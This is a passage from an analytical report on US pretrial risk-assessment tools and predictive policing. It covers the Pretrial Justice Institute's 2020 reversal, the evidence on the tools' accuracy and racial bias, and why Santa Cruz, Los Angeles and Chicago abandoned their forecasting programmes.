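The devil shift did not stop several reformers from criticising the tools, even though their criticism could help the bail industry. The industry took up their argument. In August 2020, the American Bail Coalition's director faulted the country's chief justices in *Pretrial Risk Assessment Is Biased And Indefensible* for continuing to support algorithms that harm defendants (Clayton, 2020). Fear of helping the industry may still have kept the Northern California affiliate neutral.

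### The Pretrial Justice Institute gives up its tool

On 7 February 2020, nine months before California voted, the Pretrial Justice Institute withdrew its support for pretrial risk tools. Its formal position changed less than the apology suggests. The institute wrote that it had "consistently opposed" using the tools to make detention decisions. It now also opposed using them to set restrictions such as curfews, drug tests and electronic monitoring for people who were released.

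The claim of consistency is a little overstated. In its 2017 report card, the institute praised states where tools informed "decisions about pretrial release and detention", and suggested that a tool could identify the few people who might be unsuitable for release. It could reply that informing a decision is different from making one, and it did want a proper hearing before anyone was detained. But the distinction may be of little use to a judge who sees a high score just before deciding whether to jail someone.

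The institute gave two main reasons for its reversal. First, the tools learn from records shaped by structural racism, so no improvement in the formula would fix them. Second, some places that adopted its programme released many more people, but many did not, and racial disparities persisted in both groups. Where reform had worked, the institute now credited a commitment to jailing fewer people rather than the tool.

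Tenille Patterson, one of the institute's leaders, chose New Jersey when asked to name a state where the tools had disappointed. It was the only state to which the institute had given an A. Simonite (2020), in *Algorithms Were Supposed to Fix the Bail System. They Haven't*, reported that the state's jail population had fallen by nearly half, while its racial composition had hardly changed, at about 50% black and 30% white. New Jersey's numbers had not got worse, but the institute had started to judge reform by racial disparities. It had promised that the tools would reduce these disparities but had not scored them in 2017. By the new standard New Jersey looked like a failure, even though many fewer black people were in jail.

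This complicates the idea that support for a tool is a secondary belief. As the theory predicts, the institute kept its opposition to money bail and unnecessary detention and justified its reversal by those goals. But it also made racial justice more central to them, writing that there is "no pretrial justice without racial justice". Its goals had therefore partly changed, and a tool that once served them might no longer do so.

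The institute was unusually frank about its three-year delay, saying it had been "too focused on fighting the damaging status quo to really listen". In The Appeal's *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support For Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*, Meghan Guevara, another of its leaders, said the change had been under way for two years. That puts the start of its rethinking at about 2018, the year of the civil rights statement. Patterson also said the institute began to put more emphasis on racial justice that year.

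The institute had a financial reason to keep supporting the tools. The Arnold Foundation, which developed the PSA, had given it more than $500,000 in grants since 2017. Turning against a funder's main product is some evidence of sincerity. The institute probably did change its mind, but by 2020 it also had other reasons to drop its support, because many natural allies had turned against the tools and 27 academics had publicly urged officials to abandon them.

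### Who kept the tools

Most of the organizations that built, ran or relied on the tools did not turn against them. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research is the Arnold-funded project that distributes the PSA. In their response, *Pretrial Justice and Pretrial Assessment*, its directors conceded that a tool "alone cannot and will not" produce a fair system, but still thought that it could help as part of wider reform. A reply to Clayton in Law360 listed the American Bar Association, the Conference of Chief Justices, the National Institute of Corrections and NAPSA, the pretrial agencies' association, as supporters of the tools. NAPSA was still defending them in January 2024, and Desmarais et al. (2021) made the scientific case for them.

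Courts were less united. In January 2020, Ohio's Supreme Court voted 5–2 to remove a recommendation that every judge in the state receive a validated tool. The ACLU of Ohio had reportedly persuaded the majority. But the vote did not stop judges from using tools they already had, and Chief Justice Maureen O'Connor, who dissented, said they would keep using them. A Massachusetts commission had also rejected the tools a month before the Ohio vote. Critics seem to have been more successful at stopping new mandates than at removing tools that courts already used. Changing course is harder for a court than for an advocacy group because a court that routinely relies on a score needs a replacement before it can drop the score.

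The institute's reversal was therefore a poor guide to how many courts would stop using the tools. In 2020, an estimated 1,000 counties, roughly a third of the national total, used them, and advocacy groups found them in at least parts of 46 states. These figures are not comparable with the institute's estimate for 2017, which counted residents. In the state count, a state with one participating county also counts the same as a state where every court uses a tool.

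Newer evidence is patchy. In May 2024, RTI International (2024) was still studying six sites that received intensive help from the Arnold-funded project. Petis (2026), of the free-market R Street Institute, lists assessments among the core components of pretrial policy. The tools clearly remain in use, but there appears to be no national count for 2025 or 2026, so nobody can say with much confidence whether they have spread or declined since 2020.

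The advocates have not returned to their old positions. In December 2025, the Pretrial Justice Institute still had its 2020 reversal on its website. In May 2026, the National Association for Public Defense re-uploaded its *Statement on Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019), which still defers to local defenders.

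## Did the evidence on pretrial risk tools support the reversal?

The Pretrial Justice Institute withdrew its support for pretrial risk tools in February 2020 but did not publish its full evidence until nine months later, in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020). The institute argued that the tools predict poorly, that they are biased against black, Hispanic and Indigenous people, and that courts use them to justify needless supervision and detention.

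*Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (Barabas, Benjamin and colleagues, 2019), a letter sent to an Illinois court commission in June, had already set out much of the technical argument. Eighteen people signed that copy. By July the letter had 27 signatories, from universities including MIT, Harvard and Princeton, according to the Berkman Klein Center. They thought no technical fix could solve the problems.

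Three specialists in risk assessment answered the institute in an open letter, which became Desmarais, Monahan and Austin's *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2021). Nineteen other scholars endorsed the letter, including Matthew DeMichele and Sandra Mayson. The institute had cited research by both DeMichele and Mayson against the tools, but neither accepted its conclusion.

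### Do the tools predict poorly?

The institute's main statistic was 0.644, a measure of how well the PSA predicts missed court dates. It means that if one released person who missed court and one who didn't are chosen at random, the person who missed court will have the higher score about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would get 50% and a perfect tool 100%. Researchers in many disciplines consider anything below 70% poor, though some in criminal justice accept 64% to 70%.

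Both sides relied on the research behind this number. The institute took it from a 2018 analysis of Kentucky data by DeMichele and others. Desmarais and colleagues cited the later article, *Public safety assessment* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2020), as one of the studies showing that pretrial tools predict violent crime much better than chance. Both descriptions can be true, because a tool can do much better than chance and still often be wrong.

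Violence is especially hard to predict because it is rare. In the data that researchers used to build the PSA, 8% of people with a violence flag were arrested for a violent crime, compared with 2% of people without one. Barabas and colleagues correctly concluded that the most accurate forecast would be that nobody will commit a violent crime before trial. They also made the stronger claim that no tool can adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's. That goes too far, because flagged people were four times as likely to be arrested, though the flag doesn't identify which of them will be violent.

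Whether an 8% risk is high depends on what a court does about it. It might justify a weekly phone call, but jailing everyone with a flag would mean jailing 11 or 12 people who would have avoided the kind of arrest it predicts for each one who would not. The risk labels also don't show the probabilities behind them. About 74% of people in the PSA's highest risk group would avoid a new arrest if released, and Robinson and Koepke question whether judges realise this in *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019), a paper commissioned by the MacArthur Foundation.

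The critics had a stronger argument about flight. Judges are supposed to worry about people who flee prosecution, but the tools predict missed court dates, which often result from a late bus, a work shift or a lack of childcare. According to the institute, only 3% of people released on felony charges fail to appear and are still missing a year later. Desmarais and colleagues said little about this objection.

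Their main reply was that a tool only has to beat the judge, who often has just a few minutes for each case. In decades of research across many fields, statistical formulas have predicted behaviour better than unaided people. The standard is reasonable, but the PSA did badly against it in the first randomised trial of such a tool in real courts, in Dane County, Wisconsin. If a case number ended in an even digit, court staff gave the judge the PSA scores and a recommendation. Otherwise, the judge decided without them.

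Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data from the trial to compare decisions by the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA's recommendation alone. They counted a decision as an error if it required cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone without cash bail who then misbehaved. Seeing the PSA did not reduce the judge's error rate. For both missed court dates and violent arrests, following the PSA's recommendation automatically would have produced significantly more errors than the judge made, and many more people would have had to post cash unnecessarily.

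This does not quite show that the judge estimated risk better, because a more lenient local table might have turned the same scores into recommendations with fewer errors. But the scores also look weak. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), the final report on the trial by Danser, Greiner and colleagues, found that people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores.

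### Are they racially biased?

Part of this dispute is arithmetic. Suppose a tool flags some people as high risk in two groups of 1,000. In both groups, police later rearrest 60% of the flagged people and 20% of the rest. Overall, they rearrest 40% of group A and 30% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged but never rearrested | 200 | 100 |
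| Not flagged but rearrested | 100 | 150 |
| Not flagged and never rearrested | 400 | 600 |

A flag means a 60% chance of rearrest in both groups. Statisticians call this calibration, and Robinson and Koepke accept that several widely used tools have it. But among people who are never rearrested, the tool flags 200 of 600 (33%) in group A and 100 of 700 (14%) in group B, so those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged.

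Better programming would not remove this gap. If *r* is a group's rearrest rate and *f* is the share the tool flags, then 0.6*f* + 0.2(1 − *f*) = *r*, so *f* = (*r* − 0.2) ÷ 0.4. Among people who are never rearrested, the share flagged is 0.4*f* ÷ (1 − *r*). When *r* goes up, *f* goes up and 1 − *r* goes down, so this share rises. The same happens with any calibrated flag that is sometimes wrong, whenever the groups have different rearrest rates. A designer could equalise the errors by using a lower threshold for group B, but then a flag would indicate a different chance of rearrest in each group.

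The institute had real figures of this kind from the Center for Justice Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2019), which studied more than 175,000 New York City defendants. Among those who were not rearrested, a hypothetical tool would have classified 23% of black defendants as high risk, compared with 17% of Hispanic and 10% of white defendants.

The news organisation ProPublica started the public argument in 2016 with an investigation of COMPAS, a tool used in Florida. It reported that black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled high risk. Desmarais and colleagues cited several studies that found its analysis flawed, but a tool can produce unequal errors whether or not that analysis was sound. As Chicago Policy Review's *Risk Assessment Instruments as a Part of Bail Reform* explains, ProPublica judged COMPAS by its error rates, while the tool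 satisfied a different definition of fairness, calibration, which requires a score to indicate the same risk for each group. No imperfect tool can satisfy both definitions when the groups' rearrest rates differ. More data can't settle whether it is more important for a score to be a reliable guide to risk or for its mistakes to fall equally on each group.

The civil rights groups' objection to biased arrest records would apply even if a tool forecast arrests perfectly. Barabas and colleagues cite research finding that black and white people used marijuana at similar rates. Yet police were 83% more likely to arrest black people than white people for it at age 22, and 235% more likely at 27.

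Desmarais and colleagues agreed that the records are biased, but pointed out that judges read the same records. Anyone can see how much weight a published formula gives to each fact, and its makers can change the weights, neither of which is true of a judge's intuition. This is persuasive if the alternative to a tool is a judge skimming an arrest record. But the civil rights groups that Robinson and Koepke describe wanted simple rules under which courts would release most people automatically and hold a thorough hearing for the few whom prosecutors wanted to detain, which would require far fewer predictions from anyone. Much of the disagreement is about which of these alternatives is realistic.

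A tool can also be biased without making the system more unequal. Desmarais and colleagues argued that nobody had shown that tools worsen racial disparities, because showing this requires comparing decisions made with a tool to decisions made without one. They were right, and the Wisconsin trial later found no significant change in its measures of racial fairness. The wider research is thin. UMass Chan Medical School's *Bringing Data to the Debate on Risk Assessments* reviewed 21 articles on 13 tools, and about half of the articles only compared outcomes before and after a tool was introduced, when other things may also have changed.

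### What happened when judges saw the scores?

The institute's complaint about detention was partly that counties misused the tools. In its 2019 survey, 73% of counties with a tool said they used it in deciding whether to release or detain people, a use the institute opposed. Desmarais and colleagues replied with studies in which detention fell when judges had the scores. Where detention did not fall, they mostly blamed judges for ignoring the tool.

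Stevenson, a law professor, found in 2018 that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory. More than half the gain had disappeared by the start of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

In a report for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Doleac also calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. It actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%. The median judge overruled the presumption of release without money bail for about two-thirds of these defendants.

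From these numbers, the tool's advice seems to have been much more lenient than the judges' decisions. That is a fair defence of the formula but a weaker defence of adopting it, because the same judges would still decide each case.

Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the tool's recommendations changed but its predictions did not, and found that the recommendations themselves affected judges' decisions. Judges may also interpret the same risk label differently for different defendants. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* describes a 2019 finding that judges were more likely to override a release recommendation for moderate-risk defendants who were black. (It credits the study to Stevenson, but the study appears to be Albright's.) Even a calibrated tool could therefore widen a racial gap.

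The evidence from New Jersey looks much better. The research organisation MDRC compared the first year of the state's 2017 reform with a prediction, based on earlier trends, of what would have happened without it. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019) found that courts released more people without conditions and that people spent less time in jail in the month after arrest. The number who spent ten or more days in jail fell by a third, according to Law360's *NJ Bail Reform Sees Strides Despite Growing Pains*.

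But the tool was only one of five parts of the reform. New Jersey also nearly ended money bail, allowed judges to detain people without bail, set up a supervision programme and put time limits on prosecutions. The evaluation can't show how much of the improvement came from the PSA. The same problem affects the Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026), which reports good results from jail reduction in New Orleans and in Lucas County, Ohio, where a risk tool was one of many changes.

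New Jersey's police also used the PSA when deciding whether to seek a warrant that would put someone in jail until a first hearing. At the start of 2017, the state attorney general's guidelines let officers consider seeking one for people who scored 4 or more out of 6. In May, the attorney general lowered the threshold to 3, which put more people at risk of a night or two in jail because of their score, even though the formula hadn't changed.

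The Wisconsin trial is a better test of the tool itself, because it assigned the tool to cases at random. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases. The judge required no cash from 705 of the 948 people whose scores were available to the judge, and from 705 of the 943 whose scores were not.

The tool changed some decisions, making the court harsher toward people with a score of 5 for risk of new arrest. In the final results, the court granted 45% of them release without cash bail when the score was available, compared with 58% when it wasn't. But the rearrest rate was 28% with the tool and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Danser and colleagues also found no significant effect on missed court dates, violent arrests or days in jail before the case ended.

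The researchers suggested that the scores were too weak and that bail itself hardly works. Their best guess was that only about 5% of people would misbehave if released without cash bail but not if they had to post it. The rest would do the same thing either way, so even a perfect forecast would have been of little use to a judge choosing between the two. In 2020, the institute had made the related point that no research connects particular scores with conditions of release that work. This criticism is less dramatic than the charge of racism, but it may have held up best.

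In June 2026, *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues) reported a larger trial in Utah, covering 9,855 cases in four counties where judges decided from written files without a hearing. The PSA favoured release in about two-thirds of cases. Judges required cash bail in roughly 80% of those cases when they could not see its recommendation, and in 72% when they could. As a share of all cases, that was 52.7% without the recommendation and 46.1% with it.

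So judges moved towards the tool but still mostly ignored its recommendations to release. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the judge and the tool disagreed in about 30% of cases when the judge could not see the recommendation, and the tool was usually harsher. The same formula can therefore encourage release in one place and bail in another, depending on the local table and on what judges were already doing. This means there is no general answer for a national organisation asking whether the tools reduce detention.

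Imai and colleagues also asked whether Utah's judges made better decisions with the PSA. The answer depended on how much harm one attributes to cash bail, a new crime and unnecessary detention. The more harmful one considers bail, the more often the decisions made with the PSA are better. The researchers also point out that an ordinary risk score predicts what someone will do if released without bail, but a judge needs to know whether bail would change that, which the score doesn't predict.

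*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines concern about legitimacy as a reason judges respond to the tools as they do. A score that misrepresents a person's risk can discredit the judge who relied on it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reassigns cases from the Wisconsin trial to simulated judges with various biases, and the tool's estimated effect changes with how those judges respond to it. This is another reason not to assume that a result from one courthouse will hold elsewhere.

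### Could new findings explain the timing?

Some of the evidence did change between 2017 and 2020. Kentucky was among the successes that the five defence groups listed in 2017 and dropped in 2019, after Stevenson's results had made it look much less impressive. The institute began its own rethinking at about the same time as the Kentucky findings. The defence groups and the institute were probably both reacting partly to disappointing results.

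But much of the case against the tools was older than that. According to the institute, King County, Washington, rejected them in 2012, partly because of fears about racial disparities in its jails. The institute's claim that the violence flag is wrong more than nine times in ten is based on a report that the PSA's developer published in 2014, three years before the institute gave states points for using such tools. The defence groups endorsed the tools for "all jurisdictions" a year after ProPublica published its investigation.

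The new evidence on the tools was mixed. MDRC published encouraging results from New Jersey in November 2019, three months before the institute's reversal. In December, Robinson and Koepke, who were sympathetic to the opponents, wrote that there was still too little research to say whether the tools generally reduce jailing or racial disparities. The Wisconsin trial could have had more influence, but its preliminary results appeared in December 2020 and its final ones in 2024, after these organisations had changed their positions.

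The evidence available in early 2020 was a good reason to expect less from the tools and to judge them place by place, which was roughly the defence groups' eventual position. It did not show that every tool should be abandoned. That conclusion also depends on how much weight one gives to unequal errors, and on whether one compares the tools with today's judges or with a system that releases almost everyone.

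In the November report, the institute wrote that its new position was driven "first and foremost" by "a strengthening commitment to racial equity", and it presented the research on accuracy as further support.

The institute had also changed whom it listened to. Experts were publicly divided well before the reversal, so it could have found respectable academic support for either position. In July 2019, three of the letter's signatories wrote in *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools* that the tools offer "more magical thinking than helpful forecasting" about violence. Two days later, Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin (2019) defended the tools in *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*. In November 2020, the institute sided with the critics and recommended a vision of reform from the Leadership Conference, whose objections it had once failed to heed.

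More discussion among experts might not have changed this. Desmarais, Monahan and Mayson belonged to the same MacArthur Foundation project as Robinson, Koepke and Vincent Southerland, who signed the 2019 letter, and the project's members reviewed drafts of Robinson and Koepke's paper. The advocacy coalition framework implies that good data and a respected shared forum should help opponents learn from each other. Here, people on both sides accepted that arrest records are biased but still disagreed about whether courts should use the tools.

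## Why did early adopters drop predictive policing?

Police departments mostly gave up predictive policing quietly, because officers found it unhelpful or because the money ran out. Public condemnation tended to come later, often from city councils rather than the police. For Santa Cruz, Los Angeles and Chicago, it therefore helps to ask separately when the police stopped using the software, whether anyone publicly turned against it, and whether the stated reason was the real one.

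### How the forecasts work

PredPol, the best-known place-based product, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. The idea is that a burglary makes another burglary nearby more likely for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested a version that divided police districts into boxes 150 metres wide and estimated a crime rate for each one:

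λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the expected rate of crime in box *n* at time *t*, and μₙ is the box's long-run background rate. Each past crime in the box, at time *tᵢ*, initially raises the rate by θω, and this increase fades at a speed set by ω. On average, each crime sets off θ more. Every morning the software re-estimated these numbers from the past year's crime reports and marked the 20 boxes with the highest rates for each 12-hour shift. Officers patrolled those boxes when they had time.

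The map changed slowly, despite the talk of aftershocks. On average, 97% of the boxes in one Los Angeles division reappeared the next day, and 62% were still there 30 days later. Much of the forecast therefore listed places with a long record of theft, which local officers may well have known already.

Chicago's Strategic Subject List made forecasts about people instead of places. In its first version, in 2013, a person's score rose with the number of people they had been arrested with who later became homicide victims, and with the number of victims one step further away in the co-arrest network. Police put 426 people on that list. Later versions dropped the network and used factors such as age at latest arrest, weapons arrests and times shot. They scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, which came to 399,412 people by July 2018, according to the Chicago Office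 of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The scores therefore covered people arrested for non-violent misdemeanours but not people who had been shot and never arrested.

### The feedback argument

Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. A program predicts more crime in the first and sends the only spare patrol there, where officers record one offence a day. After 30 days the totals are 90 and 40. The forecast now looks better supported, although the two neighbourhoods are still equally prone to crime.

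Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that such a loop can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. They also devised corrections that a department could apply without rewriting the software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated patrols in Baltimore and found that they were spread less evenly after about a year than on the first day.

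In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac produced the most influential evidence against PredPol by running drug-crime records from Oakland, California, through its published algorithm. The algorithm would have targeted black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*.

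PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, had a good answer to this. He replied in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that the company did not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. It used reports of crimes with a clear victim, such as car theft and burglary. Sending a patrol to a street doesn't produce reports of stolen cars the way it can produce drug arrests, so the feedback loop should be much weaker.

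Victims' reports have their own bias, because people who distrust the police report fewer crimes. Zach Friend, a former Santa Cruz police analyst who also served on PredPol's board, acknowledged this. But this bias would tend to send too few patrols to neighbourhoods where people distrust the police, not too many.

The evidence that the forecasts fell unequally is better. The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 American cities and counties, using data that the company had left exposed online. In 20 of the 38, most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median area or not at all, while the same was true of most black residents in only four. A 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders had already estimated that Latino residents of Indianapolis would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The researchers found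 a way to reduce the gap that made the forecasts somewhat less accurate, but PredPol did not adopt it. MacDonald said that the change would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

In the 11 departments that supplied arrest records, The Markup found that arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime there that day. Most departments refused to share their data, so this finding is far from conclusive. But the feedback loop depends on officers acting on the forecasts, and there isn't much evidence that they did.

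Lists of people are more exposed to this feedback problem. Los Angeles's LASER programme ranked "chronic offenders" by points, including one for every "quality police contact" in the past two years. Officers used the list to decide whom to look for, and finding someone could lead to another contact and so another point. In Chicago, officers were about 50% more likely to fill in a contact card for people on the first list than for similar people who weren't on it.

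### Did the forecasts reduce crime?

Police and PredPol's founders could cite a field trial in Los Angeles. Between 2011 and 2013, Mohler and colleagues had both the algorithm and a human crime analyst draw maps for three police divisions, then chose at random which map officers would get each day. Officers didn't know whether the algorithm or the analyst had drawn their map. The researchers reported that patrols using the algorithm's maps cut crime by an average of 7.4%, while the analyst's maps had no significant effect.

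The algorithm was clearly better than analysts at picking boxes. In the Southwest division, on days when officers were not using its map, its boxes contained 4.7% of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles. The analyst's boxes contained 2.1%, and random boxes would have contained about 1%. The algorithm also did better than analysts in two districts of Kent, England, by 9.8% to 6.8% in one and 6.8% to 4.0% in the other.

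Even so, nearly every marked box had no crime. The Southwest figure is based on 46 crimes over 117 days, or about one crime for every 100 boxes at 40 boxes a day. In 2023, journalists compared 23,631 of the company's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with later crime reports and found that fewer than 100 were correct, which is less than 0.5 per cent. The tests counted crimes differently, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but an officer in either place would rarely have seen a forecast come true.

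The claim that crime fell by 7.4% is weaker than the claim about accuracy. The researchers randomised the maps but not the time officers spent in the boxes, and the 7.4% comes from a comparison of days with more and less patrol time. Officers have more spare time on quiet days, so some of the apparent effect could be due to quiet days having less crime anyway. The estimated effects of the two kinds of map also differ by less than their combined margin of error.

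The targeted crimes were about as frequent on the algorithm's days as on the analyst's. Foothill division recorded 346 on the algorithm's 62 days and 347 on the analyst's 62. In North Hollywood, the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit of a few per cent, but it doesn't establish one.

Two of the seven authors had founded PredPol, three sat on its board of advisers, and the other two worked for the police forces in the trial. The authors disclosed the company ties. These affiliations make the lack of independent replication more of a problem, though they are no reason to dismiss the results. The nearest thing to an outside test was a 2014 experiment in which a different forecasting programme did not reduce property crime compared with ordinary maps of crime hot spots.

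There is good evidence that concentrating patrols on hot spots reduces crime, so a department that replaced random patrols with PredPol might well have seen an improvement. But most large departments already mapped crime, so the software had to be better than their existing maps.

### Santa Cruz stopped long before the ban

Santa Cruz adopted predictive policing when its budget was tight, and the first results looked good. According to Good Times' *Was It Racist?*, burglaries during the six-month pilot were 11% lower than in the previous six months, but only 4% lower than in the same period a year earlier. The year-on-year comparison is fairer because burglary varies with the seasons, and a 4% change in a small city could easily be chance.

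The city also had ties to the company through Ryan Coonerty, a former mayor who helped raise more than $1 million for PredPol and ran its government relations until 2013. If adopting a tool creates interests in keeping it, as the theory holds, Santa Cruz should have been one of the last places to give PredPol up.

It's not clear when the police stopped using predictive policing. City staff dated it to shortly after Andy Mills became chief in 2017, but Mills said in 2018 that he had built the system into his approach to neighbourhood policing. When Good Times asked him about it in 2020, he checked with a sergeant, who recalled that many officers had largely stopped using the system before Mills arrived because they didn't think it was working. Mills may therefore have ended a programme that many officers had already abandoned.

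The public reversal was a separate decision by the city council. Mayor Justin Cummings and two other council members proposed a ban in January 2020, before the protests over George Floyd's death, though the protests probably made it easier to pass in June. The ordinance also covered facial recognition. Cummings argued that biased policing produces biased data, whereas officers had complained that the forecasts were no use.

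Mills supported the ban but blamed his department's use of the software more than the software itself. He told the Los Angeles Times that it could have been effective if officers had used it to solve problems with residents, rather than "to do purely enforcement". KQED's *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?* reports that at the council meeting he backed a ban that would last until researchers had proved the technology.

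PredPol risked little by supporting the ordinance, since Santa Cruz was no longer a customer. MacDonald wrote to the council that the company was ready "to offer our services to the city again", as Government Technology's *Santa Cruz, Calif., Bans Predictive Policing Technology* reported, and he recommended the same standard for every technology the city bought. He told Good Times that he didn't regard the ordinance as a ban.

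### Los Angeles blamed its budget

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began using PredPol in 2011 and eventually offered it to every division, but only for car theft and theft from vehicles. The department also ran LASER during this period to reduce gun violence. In 2018 an activist group, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, published a critical report and asked the department's inspector general to investigate, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. The civilian Police Commission ordered a review that August.

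For the *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), the staff of Los Angeles Police Commission Inspector General Mark Smith wanted to know whether crime fell when officers spent more time in the forecast areas, but they couldn't trust the records of where officers had been. For one division, the department's main system logged 3,877 hours in PredPol boxes during 2018, while PredPol's own system logged 901. For another, the main system logged 9 hours and PredPol's logged 373. Up to a third of the hours logged in LASER zones came from police cars parked at police buildings inside the zones.

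The inspectors also looked at 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes in January 2019. About 74% lasted less than a minute, so in most cases officers were probably just driving past. This suggests that the forecasts did little harm to most people in those areas, but also makes it hard to believe they did much good. The inspectors concluded only that the data could not show whether the programmes worked.

LAPD dropped LASER the following month and kept PredPol. In October 2019 it announced a new unit to oversee its data programmes and promised to consult residents before adding more, which suggests it still meant to use such programmes. On 15 April 2020, Chief Michel Moore ended the use of PredPol with immediate effect. He cited the city's financial crisis and the pandemic, according to BuzzFeed News. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition credited "the community rising up".

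The budget probably explains why the decision came in April 2020, because the department had been reforming the programme only six months earlier. The mayor had frozen new contracts, and The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes Moore as projecting costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars". PredPol had been supplying the software free in March 2019, which counts against the budget explanation, but perhaps that arrangement was about to end.

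The LAPD quietly dropped PredPol, which was easy to cut because Chief Michel Moore could not show after a review that the software reduced crime, and keeping it meant more hostile public meetings. Activists had helped create this situation by asking for the review, even if they didn't persuade Moore that they were right. According to the Los Angeles Times, he had earlier rejected the charge that PredPol unfairly targeted black and Latino neighbourhoods.

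### Chicago's grant ran out

Chicago kept using its list for three years after the first serious evaluation of it in 2016. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, compared the 426 people on the first list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed over the next year. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this estimate is based on only nine arrests among people on the list.

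Police told the researchers they had used the list to look for suspects after shootings. This could explain the extra arrests, and perhaps some of those arrests solved crimes. But the list was supposed to prevent violence, and the department had given commanders almost no guidance on how to use it for that. Most just told officers to make contact with the people on it. Nobody mentioned the list in over two-thirds of the command presentations the researchers observed.

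The forecasts had the same difficulty with rare events as the violence flags in pretrial tools. People on the list were 233 times as likely to be murdered as the average resident, but 99.3% of them were not murdered that year. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims were on the list.

The department replied that the study covered an obsolete version of the model. By the time RAND published it, the department was using version five. The model's developers at the Illinois Institute of Technology said that a newer version was much better, and that 29% of the 400 people it ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months. But nobody evaluated versions two to five, and the department did not update the scores from August 2016 until January 2019, when it launched a sixth version.

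The Chicago Office of Inspector General also found that officers misunderstood the scores. One commander estimated that 95% of the people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department's data identified 16.3% as confirmed members. Prosecutors and the county sheriff also received scores, without instructions on how to use them.

In August 2019 the department told the inspectors that it would shut the programme down. Its federal grant ended on 30 September, and it closed the programme on 1 November. The grants had totalled $3.8 million, and as late as January 2019 the department had no plan for running the model without them. It had not obtained the algorithm from the institute.

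The department most likely ended the programme because it lacked money. The inspectors' critical findings came out in January 2020, after the programme had closed, but their inquiry was under way before the department decided to end it. The criticism may have discouraged officials from looking for new funds. The department did not publicly reverse its support. It said it might develop similar programmes in future and had intended its models as examples for other cities.

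### After the exits

Smaller departments often gave blunter reasons for leaving. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, lists several. Mountain View, California, spent more than $60,000 over five years and called the results mixed. Palo Alto got no value from the software, and Rio Rancho, New Mexico, complained that it provided no substantially new information. Hagerstown, Maryland, found that crimes reported at a police station had skewed the forecasts. Pittsburgh, by contrast, suspended its programme in June 2020 over concerns about racial bias, and the councils of New Orleans and Oakland passed bans within the next seven months.

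The dates in The Markup's data also suggest that many departments stopped using predictive policing before the political climate changed. For 20 of the 38 places, the forecasts it analysed end before January 2021, and for 14 of those they end before George Floyd was killed. These dates are only a rough guide, because an end date may reflect a gap in the data rather than a cancelled contract.

The other 18 were still receiving forecasts in late January 2021. The leaked files covered 70 clients in all, including private security firms, a Venezuelan oil field and a user in Bahrain who was trying to predict protests. Without the leak, much of this would not have become public, so a count of announced exits is a poor guide to how many users remained.

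PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, hired Geolitica's engineers and acquired parts of its technology. SoundThinking already sold software for directing patrols, so crime forecasting continued as a business after the Geolitica brand disappeared. There appears to be no national list of the American departments that use such products.

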